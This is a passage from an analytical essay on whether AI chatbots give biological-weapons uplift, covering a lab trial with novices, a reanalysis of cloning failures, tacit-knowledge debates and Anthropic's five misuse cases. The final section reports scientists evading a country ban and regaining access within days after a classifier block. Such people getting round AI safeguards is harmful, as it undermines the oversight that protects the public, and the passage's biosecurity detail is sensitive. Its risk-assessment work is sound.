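Yet when the researchers asked at the end which resources had helped, people in both groups named YouTube more often than any individual model. This doesn't quite show that people found videos more helpful than AI, because they could choose among AI products from three companies and may have split their votes. But they still used YouTube a great deal despite having all these models available for eight weeks.

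Hong and colleagues think the reason is that working without contaminating a sample and seeing whether cells look healthy are easier to learn by watching than by reading. People who searched YouTube more also tended to do better at cell culture, especially in the web-only group, though the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

Cell culture is a problem for this explanation, because it depends heavily on that kind of skill and yet was the task where text-based models appeared to help most. It was also much easier than the designers had assumed, since more than half of the web-only group managed it. Videos, which both groups had, may explain that high success rate. The models could then have helped with what videos leave out, such as the order of the steps and what to try next after a failure. The researchers found that participants readily got usable step-by-step instructions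 for cell culture from the models, which fits this account, but the trial can't confirm it because it did not vary access to videos.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Hong and colleagues attribute the first group's loss of confidence to the models rather than to general frustration, because both groups found the work about equally frustrating and demanding.

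That seems right, and the second change is just as informative. People who struggled without a model imagined a better assistant than the one the others had. Outsiders who judge the danger of chatbots from impressive transcripts may make the same mistake. In the study of written questions, models made beginners more confident in their answers, but people in the laboratory could check the models' advice against frequent, unambiguous feedback, such as dead cells or samples that failed a measurement.

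The models performed worst in molecular cloning, where participants had to identify the right pieces of DNA from their sequences and choose the materials for joining them. The models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, a senior member of the research team, described answers that "looked plausible but were wrong" in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026).

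### Where the cloning attempts failed

The first reports did not establish how much of the failure at cloning was due to poor laboratory technique and how much to bad advice. On the original figures, technique looked like the main problem. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested any materials, the researchers originally counted 56 as requesting the correct ones, yet only 12 completed the task. If that count was right, nearly four out of five people with the correct materials failed at the bench.

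In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues) reports that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones. Requesting the correct pieces along with others doesn't show that a person knew which ones were needed, so the researchers looked at what each person had used in their last attempt.

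| Stage reached by people with models | Number | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right components | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 48 had therefore gone wrong or dropped out before laboratory skill could have decided the outcome. Of those 48, 17 never requested materials, and their failures are hard to interpret because some had left the trial. Leaving them out, 31 people chose the wrong components or method and 17 failed after choosing correctly, so a choice that people could make entirely on a computer stopped more of them than the bench work did.

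The models were partly responsible. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes and responded poorly to badly written prompts. The second finding makes it hard to separate the models' failures from the beginners', because both contribute when a beginner leaves out something important and the model answers anyway. An expert would have supplied the missing information or recognised that the answer couldn't be right.

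These counts cover only people with models, so they don't show that wrong advice did more harm than no advice. People with only the web also had to choose the components, and 14 of 76 completed the task, slightly more than in the model group. The models may have sped up the choice without improving it.

### Whether four in ten could do the bench work

Of the 29 people who had a workable design, 12 completed the cloning, a laboratory success rate of 41%, which is about twice what the original figures implied. Rodriguez and colleagues present this rate as an upper figure and concede that the people without a workable design might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

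They are right to be cautious, because the 29 were not a random selection of beginners. People who identified the right components from a long list were probably more careful, quicker to learn or better at questioning a model, all of which would also help in the laboratory. This is likely because the same few people tended to succeed at several of the trial's tasks.

Sorting people by their last attempt creates another problem. Someone might have chosen the right components in the fourth week, failed because of poor technique, blamed the design, and switched to a worse one. The reanalysis would count this person as having chosen the wrong components rather than as having poor technique. Nobody knows how often this happened, but beginners who can't tell why an experiment failed would be especially prone to it.

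Even without these problems, 12 out of 29 is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

We can still estimate how much the wrong choices could have mattered. If all 31 people who used the wrong components or method had been given the right design and had then succeeded at the same rate of 41%, about 13 more would have completed the cloning, and the share of the model group that did so would have risen from 16% to about 32%. At half that success rate, the share would have been about 24%, and if none of them had succeeded, it would have stayed at 16%. The true figure is probably between these extremes, so better advice could have helped a good deal, but most people would still have failed.

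After the reanalysis, it looks as if many of the beginners never had a workable design. Before it, the trial could be read as showing that they had what they needed on paper and lacked only laboratory skill. That skill is still relevant, however, because 17 people did have a workable design and still failed after up to eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

### What newer models might change

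Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and respond much better to poor prompts. They conclude that a future trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, especially because beginners tend to write poor prompts and developers can't easily train them to write better ones.

But better advice can't replace a new human trial. A correct answer from a 2026 model shows that the right advice was available to someone who asked, but not that a beginner would have asked at the right moment, believed the answer over a conflicting one, and then done the work properly. In the written tests, beginners often did worse than the models they were using, so some of the improvement would probably not carry over to their laboratory work.

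Cloning was also only one of three core tasks. Only 14 of the 77 people with models produced the virus, so better cloning advice alone could have raised the share who finished all three tasks to at most 18%. That would be a serious result, nearly three times the web-only rate. A higher share would require help with virus production, or people getting through the earlier tasks quickly enough to have more time for it.

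The reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring about newer models than about those of 2025. Much of the failure came from wrong answers to a problem that could be solved on a computer, so the trial's result probably went out of date sooner than its designers hoped. A year of progress in AI-generated text would have changed little if the main obstacle had been manual skill.

### What the trial left out

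The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt to build a weapon would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, particularly cloning. Participants also didn't have to use their own product from one stage in the next.

The work would also be riskier with a dangerous agent. A participant who is careless with a harmless virus loses a sample and starts again, but the same mistake with a harmful virus could infect them, and each new attempt would repeat that risk. The trial can't measure how well beginners would cope with this, because no responsible trial could expose them to it.

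Participants in Active Site's trial could not ask other people for help. In this respect, they were in much the same position as someone who trusted no one, although they did not have to hide anything. Such a person might depend on a model more heavily than a student would.

Other conditions made success harder. The 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and participants couldn't prepare between sessions. A determined person could continue for many months. Many of those who failed had not finished when the trial ended in August, and we can't tell from the trial how many would have succeeded with a few more months. More time would almost certainly raise the success rate in both groups. Its effect on uplift is harder to predict, because the group using AI models might extend its early lead or the other group might catch up.

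People also needed time to learn how to use the models. The post published by METR (2026) argues that a trial's results depend on the skill of its users as well as the model, and that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The trial might therefore underestimate what the same models could do later. The post nonetheless takes the result as evidence that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. These positions are compatible because the trial is good evidence about beginners who had a few weeks with the chatbots of that summer, but much weaker evidence about how much those chatbots could help more practised users.

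Active Site said in February that it intended to repeat the trial as models improve. In their November reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work, so the figures from summer 2025 remain the main public evidence on beginners in a laboratory. These figures also give later trials a baseline, and METR uses a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that policymakers could now interpret. A repeat with about 80 people in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size in the share who finish the core tasks, but could easily miss a smaller one.

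## Whether hands-on skill is a lasting barrier

Seventeen people in Active Site's trial chose a workable design and still failed at cloning. Perhaps they could have learned what to change from a better model, or perhaps they lacked a skill that nobody can put into words. If the missing skill can be written down, models will probably come to supply it and the trial's result will no longer be reassuring, but better text will help much less if it can't.

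### What words and pictures can convey

The idea of tacit knowledge in science is most closely associated with Michael Polanyi, who argued that scientists depend on learned practices and unstated standards as well as explicit methods, according to the blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). In October 2026, SecureBio scientists published *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an essay against relying on tacit knowledge for protection. In it, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues distinguish weak, somatic and communal tacit knowledge.

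Weak tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but usually don't. For example, a new tenant doesn't know that the shower runs cold when the washing machine is on until a neighbour mentions it. Once someone writes this knowledge down, other people can learn it from the text, and a language model trained on enough papers, manuals and forum posts may have learned a lot of it.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Text is nearly useless for teaching it. A video shows the rider's posture and speed but not what it feels like to start falling, so the learner still has to practise. Needing practice doesn't make the skill slow to acquire, and most children learn to ride long before they could explain how they do it.

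Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group. The cooks in a good restaurant know who will fall behind on a busy night and who will cover for them, though none of them could describe the whole arrangement. If the owner replaces them all at once, the new cooks will be slower, even with the same recipes. An organisation can record rules and roles, but a new team has to learn the rest by working together.

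AI is clearly lowering the barrier posed by the weak kind of tacit knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models can supply some tacit knowledge and give real-time advice over video and audio. Its example of a model supplying tacit knowledge is o3's score on a written test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes another written test, whose multiple-choice questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field. To answer some of them, an outsider would have to track down a paper's author. Every model scored above 63%, the score of an 80th-percentile PhD expert, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

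The answers to multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge must be written down in advance, so these tests can cover only know-how that somebody has already put into words. A model that watches live video could in principle also help with somatic skills by pointing out visible mistakes, but the one the Los Alamos researchers tried mostly distracted people.

### What the Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo lacked

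Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has made the fullest case that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. She reached this conclusion through an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes. The book that followed, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), describes weapons development as slow, expensive and rarely able to achieve what its sponsors expect, however much they spend. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says people take the opposite view because they think about biological weapons as if they were nuclear ones. By her account, analysts look at access to materials and technology, find that biological equipment is on sale because it has civilian uses, and conclude that the weapons must be easy to make.

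The most telling example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a transfer between two Soviet sites. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments. Even then, the product differed from the original. The paper reports that the factory chosen to make a smallpox weapon also needed the weapon's designers on site.

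This case is better evidence than most accounts of failed weapon projects because many of the usual explanations for failure don't apply. The staff had state backing, a physical sample, and instructions written by people who had already succeeded, but the documents were still not enough.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this partly to communal knowledge, which tends to disappear when a team splits up, and partly to how organisations manage their work. Secrecy makes both problems worse, because people learn by talking to colleagues and comparing failures, and a covert programme restricts who may talk to whom. In her earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she found the same constraints in smaller programmes, including those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult.

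Aum had money and expertise that a lone beginner would lack. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team of doctors, engineers and microbiologists, yet harmed no one when it sprayed what it believed was a biological agent from a rooftop. She says the specialists had no experience with the particular steps they were attempting and did not recognise their mistakes before moving on. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the threat of a police visit or an inspection could make programmes like Aum's stop work, move equipment and even destroy documents and stock. Such interruptions presumably set back people who are still learning by trial and error the most.

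Kathleen Vogel, who has also studied past weapons programmes, reached similar conclusions about organisation. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) summarises her work and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's on the American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes. Each stage, from research to large-scale production and testing, needed different teams, and those teams had to cooperate, so one brilliant scientist or one very good source of advice was not enough.

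But Vogel also argued in *Bioweapons proliferation* that existing ideas of tacit knowledge were insufficient for assessing the threat or designing policy. That criticism still applies, because someone can know that a project needs tacit knowledge without knowing which skills it needs or how long a motivated person would take to learn them.

### Weeks for some skills, years for others

In SecureBio's essay, Jia and colleagues place laboratory skills on a spectrum from routine execution to expert judgment and roughly estimate how long each takes to learn.

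| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring out liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common, documented failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers that often take years of practice and access to mentors to acquire. But they object that people use one term for every skill in the table, so the difficulty of the last row makes the first few look insurmountable. They also claim that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills.

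As evidence that these skills are common, the essay cites the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in which teams engineer harmless organisms. Amateurs work in community laboratories, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. The essay adds that training materials are easy to find and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

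The learning times are estimates by scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, not measurements. Still, Active Site's trial supports the times at the top of the table. The median beginner needed fewer than ten attempts to pass a pipetting test, and most beginners managed cell culture. Olvera writes that students sometimes attempt pipetting more than 50 times before it works, though the trial's test may have been easier than the work Olvera had in mind. A reader with experience of handling DNA also objected in a comment on Olvera's essay that basic hand-eye coordination is enough for most of this work.

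The trial gives less support to the idea that beginners can combine such skills. Few participants finished all three core tasks, though this was partly because of bad advice. The table shows how long each skill takes to learn separately, but a project needs several of them to work in the same month.

The degree figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they show that very many people have basic laboratory skills but not why there have been so few attacks since 1970. Either those skills are enough for serious harm and hardly anybody who has them wants to cause it, or they are not enough and some other obstacle has kept attacks rare. These explanations have opposite implications for what happens when a model makes skills easier to acquire.

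### Different tools and different aims

The historical cases are also an imperfect guide, because Stepnogorsk was trying to produce a weapon for an army and a small group might be satisfied with something much cruder. Such a group could also buy ready-made kits and search the web, which Soviet staff could not. Revill and Jefferson accept that information technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but they think neglecting the rest distorts perceptions of the threat.

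Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have predicted this kind of "de-skilling" with each new technology since the 1980s. She is right that the earlier warnings look exaggerated. But there have been few known attempts, and even five failures in five attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%.

It is also unclear whether a language model is more like the protocols that Stepnogorsk received or the scientists who came later. She treats AI instructions as one more explicit document, which the user must be able to evaluate and adapt. Unlike a document, however, a model can respond when a user reports that the third attempt failed too. It still depends on the user to notice and describe the right things, while the visiting scientists could look for themselves. A model probably falls somewhere between the protocols and the scientists, and closer to the scientists as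 cameras and models improve.

Her claim that no individual can hold all the necessary tacit knowledge is too strong as a general rule. As Marris and colleagues note, the anthrax letters of 2001 have been attributed to Bruce Ivins, a professional biologist who worked for the US Department of Defense. If that is correct, one person's knowledge was enough for an attack that killed five people. Ivins had acquired that knowledge over a career inside an institution, so the case is a reason to worry about insiders but is only weak evidence about what beginners could do.

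Student projects differ from a weapon project in almost every way that matters here. Students have a teacher who can spot mistakes, equipment maintained by others, and organisms chosen because they are safe and easy to grow. They can also discuss their work openly. In 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* objected to iGEM and do-it-yourself biology being treated as representative of the threat from rogue actors.

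The same disagreement arose on Twitter that year. Drew Endy, a founder of synthetic biology, asked Claire Marris what fraction of iGEM teams could reconstruct a viral pathogen if the contest's rules changed. She answered zero, because such teams were unlikely to have the tacit knowledge. He called that wishful thinking. Neither could prove their view, because such a contest would be too dangerous to run. Endy also complained that people confuse a pathogen with a weapon, and this confusion still affects the debate. SecureBio's essay is about completing laboratory protocols, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is writing about everything from the choice of an agent to its use, so both could be right.

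"De-skilling" can mean making biological engineering more reliable or making it possible for untrained people. At a workshop that Marris and colleagues organised, some synthetic biologists first suggested that engineering methods would remove the difficulties that had held back the Soviet programme. When this alarmed the biosecurity experts, others said they had meant something else, and one compared the field to aviation, where standard parts have made aircraft far more reliable without enabling untrained people to build one. Marris and colleagues suggest that scientists stress how easy the work is when promoting their field and how hard it is when defending it. This is a reason to discount confident statements made for either purpose.

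### When years of experience are needed

The two sides come closest to a factual disagreement over the bottom rows of SecureBio's table. Jia and colleagues argue that some expert judgment, though hard to acquire, is unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. Whether they are right depends partly on how often routine work goes wrong in ways no manual covers, and on whether trying again can substitute for finding the cause.

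In the earlier hypothetical, a ten-step plan succeeds 35% of the time. If all its failures are undocumented ones, a beginner who can't diagnose any of them but can make three attempts would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Persistence would have replaced most of the expertise. But this assumes that the attempts are independent. If the failure comes from the local water supply or a faulty incubator, it will recur every time, and the beginner could try for a year without succeeding.

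Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of Stepnogorsk is largely about the second kind of failure. It suggests that repetition makes up for inexperience less than some people expect, at least when a project has to work in a new place with its own equipment. Adjusting a procedure to local conditions, the next row up, may therefore matter more than diagnosing novel failures. SecureBio estimates that this adjustment takes months to years.

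An attacker could also choose a project that avoids the hardest skills. The 2011 analysis *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* concluded that "low tech" activities may be especially attractive to bioterrorists, although policy discussions focus on advanced research. The reader who criticised Olvera likewise thought Aum was unusually incompetent and pointed to a more methodical attack by followers of the Rajneesh movement in Oregon in 1984. That attack made hundreds of people ill but killed nobody.

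These examples show that people with little expertise can cause some harm, but not that they can cause mass casualties. The 2011 analysis also reports that repeating a well-known virus synthesis was very challenging and time-consuming even for virologists who knew the experimental system. SecureBio's claim about the simplest path would have to hold for mass casualties in particular, and nobody can responsibly publish the full case for it.

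### The RAND study of what models can put into words

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), released as a preprint in June 2025 and published by RAND that December, is the most direct challenge to the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that weapon development requires skills that are hard to put into words. They divided a technical project into "elements of success" that a model could describe in words, such as performing procedures. They also questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a laboratory task relevant to making viruses, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

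Brent and McKelvey's main example of a person managing without training is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist. He had no formal scientific education and relied heavily on what he found online to make explosives for his 2011 attack. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* stresses that written instructions were not enough for him either, because he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work considerably more complex than the manipulations used with animal viruses.

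The case shows that a determined amateur can acquire more practical skill than experts might expect, but not how often that happens, because the person chosen had already succeeded. The finding may also transfer poorly to biological weapons. A study of Aum cited by Marris and colleagues suggested that these require more tacit knowledge than chemical weapons, for which written documents may be enough for a chemist. The difference is one of degree, since Polanyi thought tacit knowledge was part of all science, and the sociologist Harry Collins has found it even in using a bread machine.

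A more basic problem with the argument is that, by the study's definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone expresses it. Anything a model can explain therefore counts as explicit, and the models' fluency can't show how much tacit knowledge remains. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to this sort of narrow definition because it covers only the weak kind of tacit knowledge.

The dialogues are also hard to reconcile with the results of Active Site's beginners, who often got wrong answers from newer models on harmless work. The most likely explanation is that Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could recognise a good reply. If so, their study is good evidence that much of the necessary advice could be put into words by late 2024, but much weaker evidence that an untrained person could have obtained and used it. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports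 their argument but still describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts.

### An experiment that could decide it

Trials so far have not separated the effects of bad advice from those of missing skill. Researchers could do this by repeating the Stepnogorsk transfer with something harmless. One laboratory would develop a process and write a protocol that specialists had checked. Beginners elsewhere would then try to reproduce the process over several months, on different equipment. One group would have only the protocol, another would also have a current model that could watch them work, and a third would have a person from the original laboratory beside them.

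Tacit knowledge would look like a temporary barrier, at least for work of that sort, if the people with the model did about as well as those with the human visitor. If they did no better than those with the protocol alone, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view would have held up in a fair test. By the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need about 40 people per group to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 50% one. The organisers could also plant two faults, one that manuals describe and one that they don't, to check SecureBio's learning times. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the Los Alamos pilot, calls for the detailed observation this would need, including where people get stuck and which new errors the AI introduces.

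Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes observing scientists who already use AI in their experiments, perhaps through the US National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health. This would be cheaper than a trial with beginners, though it would not show what untrained people can do. It would show whether models reduce the time needed to learn skills that take years, which such a trial would probably miss.

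Neither study could recreate the secrecy an attacker would need, or establish which skills a particular attack would require. To identify those skills, specialists on both sides of the argument would have to go through the same scenarios in private and mark which rows of SecureBio's table each one needs. They could publish how many scenarios need only the first three rows without describing the scenarios.

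## Who gains most from AI help

The person who learns most from a model is not necessarily the one it brings closest to a working weapon. A trained biologist may be able to act on a model's advice the same afternoon, but may have known most of it already. A beginner may learn more from the same advice and still be learning to keep cells alive a month later. People who disagree about whom to worry about often mean different things by "gain".

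### What each group already has

The table compares three kinds of user on the four parts of the human contribution.

| | People without training | People with partial or full training | Well-resourced teams and states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to ask | Little basis for picking a goal or noticing a missing step | Good in their own field, weaker outside it | Specialists in several fields, perhaps not the one they need |
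| Judging the answers | Miss most technical errors | Catch many errors in their own field | Can check one another and test ideas in a laboratory |
| Physical work | Must learn it from the start | Anything from a college course to years of practice | Trained staff and good equipment |
| Organising | Their own time and money | Colleagues, sometimes an employer's laboratory | Money, premises, suppliers and sometimes legal cover |
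| What a model could add | Explanations, a first plan, help after failures | A bridge into neighbouring fields, faster reading and design | Speed, and perhaps a substitute for a missing specialist |

People without a science background often fail before they reach a laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which such people had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using one of two AI models. Their plans were scored against 14 elements that specialists said a working protocol would need. Nine of the ten people who used Beam, Reflection's own model, scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used Kimi, a Chinese model. These scores are low, though five hours is very little time. The trial compared the models only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with having no AI.

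Gupta and colleagues tested people with slightly more training, who had taken some biology but had no degree in it. Some plans written with the model earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. They confirmed none for biological weapons, even though they gave participants the agent and the target in advance, which removed one of the choices that beginners make badly. The study could still have missed a small effect.

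Claims about how much AI helps trained people rest more on reasoning than on measurement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers, and that specialists would gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting in their own field. The planning trials only partly support this. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, GPT-4 raised experts' scores more than students', but neither gain was statistically significant. Some of Anthropic's red teamers had the opposite impression, that a model helps most where the user knows least.

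States and similar groups may gain the least in relative terms because they are already highly capable. The same review argues that even a modest improvement could matter more for them, since they can combine it with specialist staff and proprietary data. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 showed that it thought the model could probably help such teams. The review treats insiders as a separate danger. Someone who already works in a secure laboratory has passed its checks, and chatbot safeguards do little to reduce that risk.

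### Why trained people may benefit first

Critics of the focus on beginners argue that experts will get dangerous help from a model long before beginners do, because experts know what to ask, can discard bad answers, and often lack only one or two things. On this view, a trial in which beginners succeed is a late warning, because people with partial expertise will have been using the same model abilities for months or years. The critics add that Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters were not beginners.

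Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose a project needs both a sound plan and successful practical work, and that the two are independent. A model raises a beginner's chance of having a sound plan from 5% to 50%, and a biologist's from 40% to 60%. The beginner has learned far more, but if the beginner has a 1% chance of managing the practical work and the biologist has a 50% chance, the beginner's overall chance of success rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, while the biologist's rises from 20% to 30%. Although the beginner's chance increases tenfold and the biologist's by only half, the biologist's gain of 10 percentage points is much larger than the beginner's gain of 0.45.

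Measured by success rate, AI help benefits a biologist only if she still has something to learn. A specialist who could already write a sound plan would show no gain, although AI might let her finish in one year instead of two. That saving could matter a good deal to someone who has to keep a project secret.

I find the argument about timing persuasive as a warning against waiting for beginners to succeed in a trial. It is less persuasive as a criticism of every company's policy, since Anthropic's CB-2 threshold already concerns skilled teams. It also doesn't show which group poses more of the danger, because that depends on how many beginners and how many skilled people would try.

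### The reply from numbers

There are far more novices than experts. In an online discussion of Active Site's trial, one commenter used a deliberately crude model, assuming that one person in a million would kill millions of others if given the opportunity. At that rate, there would be about 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 on average, so probably none, among the country's 200,000 or so biology PhDs.

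The beginners in this model outnumber the PhDs by 1,500 to one, so they would carry out more successful attacks unless each PhD was at least 1,500 times as likely to succeed. If a beginner's chance is better than 1 in 1,500, the beginners would have more successes even if every PhD succeeded.

The next table combines these numbers with the invented success rates above to show how many extra successes the model would cause if every malicious person tried once. The PhDs' success rates stay at 20% without the model and 30% with it. Only a beginner's chance of managing the practical work changes between rows.

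| Beginner's chance at the practical work | Beginner's overall chance, without → with model | Extra successes, 300 beginners | Extra successes, 0.2 PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.05% → 0.5% | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% → 0.05% | 0.135 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005% → 0.005% | 0.0135 | 0.02 |

Beginners account for most of the added danger in the first two rows and PhDs in the third. The two groups contribute equally at a chance of about 1 in 7,000. People who agree about how good the model is and how many people are malicious can therefore still disagree about which group to worry about, because they disagree about hands-on skill. Active Site's trial can't provide the missing number, because it tested harmless tasks in a laboratory that the researchers had equipped.

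The crude model also leaves out people with a biology degree but no doctorate. SecureBio's figure of 131,500 US biology degrees a year suggests that there are something like 3 million of them in the US. If one in a million were malicious, that would be three people. If a model raised their chance of success from 2% to 5%, again an invented figure, it would add 0.09 successes. That is more than the PhDs add in any row of the table, and more than the beginners add in the last row. Comparing only novices and experts could therefore miss the group that matters most.

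Three of the model's other assumptions are doubtful. It assumes the same rate of malice in every group, though there is no evidence for or against this. It treats the groups as fixed, but a determined beginner can enrol in a course and a cult can recruit scientists, as Aum did. It also counts every success equally, although an expert's attack might be much worse than a beginner's. If it were a hundred times worse, the last column would have to be multiplied by a hundred, which would put the PhDs ahead in every row.

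### No laboratory trial with trained scientists

Nobody has published success rates for trained people from a controlled laboratory trial, though these would settle some of this. A literature review in May 2026 found 11 trials that compared biological work or planning with and without an AI model. Only two, the Los Alamos pilot and Active Site's trial, took place in a laboratory, and both tested beginners.

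No trial with experienced scientists appears to have come out since. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, from September, mentions junior researchers who successfully edited genes with help from CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that plans such experiments. It describes no comparison group, so we can't tell how they would have done without the system. OpenAI's work with Red Queen Bio had the same limitation. Reflection says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models. Those trials won't show how much AI helps experienced scientists if Reflection recruits the same kind of people as it did for its planning trial.

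Experts are harder to study partly because they differ so much from one another. A postdoctoral researcher with three years of experience and a professor with twenty are both experts, and a small trial could easily put more of the professors in one group. One proposal is a crossover trial, in which each scientist does one task with a model and a matched task without it, and half of them start with the model. Each person is then compared with themselves. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed is roughly

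*n* = 7.84 × 2(1 − *r*) / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations and *r* is the correlation between one person's results on the two tasks. For an effect of half a standard deviation and a correlation of 0.7, this gives about 20 people. A trial with two separate groups would need about 125.

The saving is large enough to make such a trial practical. People who use the model first, however, may carry what they learned into the second task, which would shrink the measured effect. Researchers would do better to measure how long people take than whether they finish, since most experienced scientists would finish a routine task with or without help.

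### Anthropic's five cases

Without trials, the most direct public evidence on trained users is records of what some of them asked AI for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Subject of the research | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did |
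|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Later, editing of the research write-ups | Blocked the original request, for a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Study design, data analysis and editing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
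| A catalogue of animal venoms and software to optimise them | Help with developing both | Largely let the work proceed |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Help with the computer work and progress reports | Largely let the work proceed |

Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, but it described its classifier as stopping the requests only in the first case, and the people behind that platform regained access within days. Some headlines simplified this. For example, Gounder (2026) says in the subtitle of *Anthropic report* that the company blocked five chats.

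The classifier allowed the last two cases by design. Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were experts working on new compounds that might become painkillers or other medicines. A filter cannot distinguish harmful from legitimate purposes by the science alone. The company concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. This follows from the argument about experts, because a safeguard designed for beginners did little to restrict skilled people.

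The scientists' intentions are unknown, and Anthropic says it is not claiming that they meant harm. But it had reasons for suspicion. The first case involved a military research institute, for example, and in the fifth a researcher asked for deliberately vague descriptions in progress reports. In all five cases, people had evaded Anthropic's ban on use in certain countries.

Specialists interpret this evidence differently. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from the cases whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. He said all the pathogens were current public health threats, and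 the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases. Someone who hides their location might work for a secret programme, or might be a scientist who wants the best tools for an ordinary career. Another expert, who asked for anonymity, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting around a regional block.

Koblentz's caution seems right to me, because an outsider would need publication records, funding and much else to judge a programme's purpose. Anthropic presented the cases as evidence that state actors of concern pursue dual-use research and routinely evade its controls, not as evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

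The cases are also weak evidence of uplift. These scientists already had training and institutional affiliations, and some probably had the biological samples too. Anthropic judged that its models gave the bird flu researcher limited, mostly clerical help. The grant application took an hour instead of far longer, but the experiments it would fund would still take as long as before. The five cases don't show that experts misuse models more than beginners do, because Anthropic chose them for being notable, and a beginner who asks openly for a weapon is more likely to be refused at once or to use a model that no company monitors.

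### Plots in which someone consulted a chatbot

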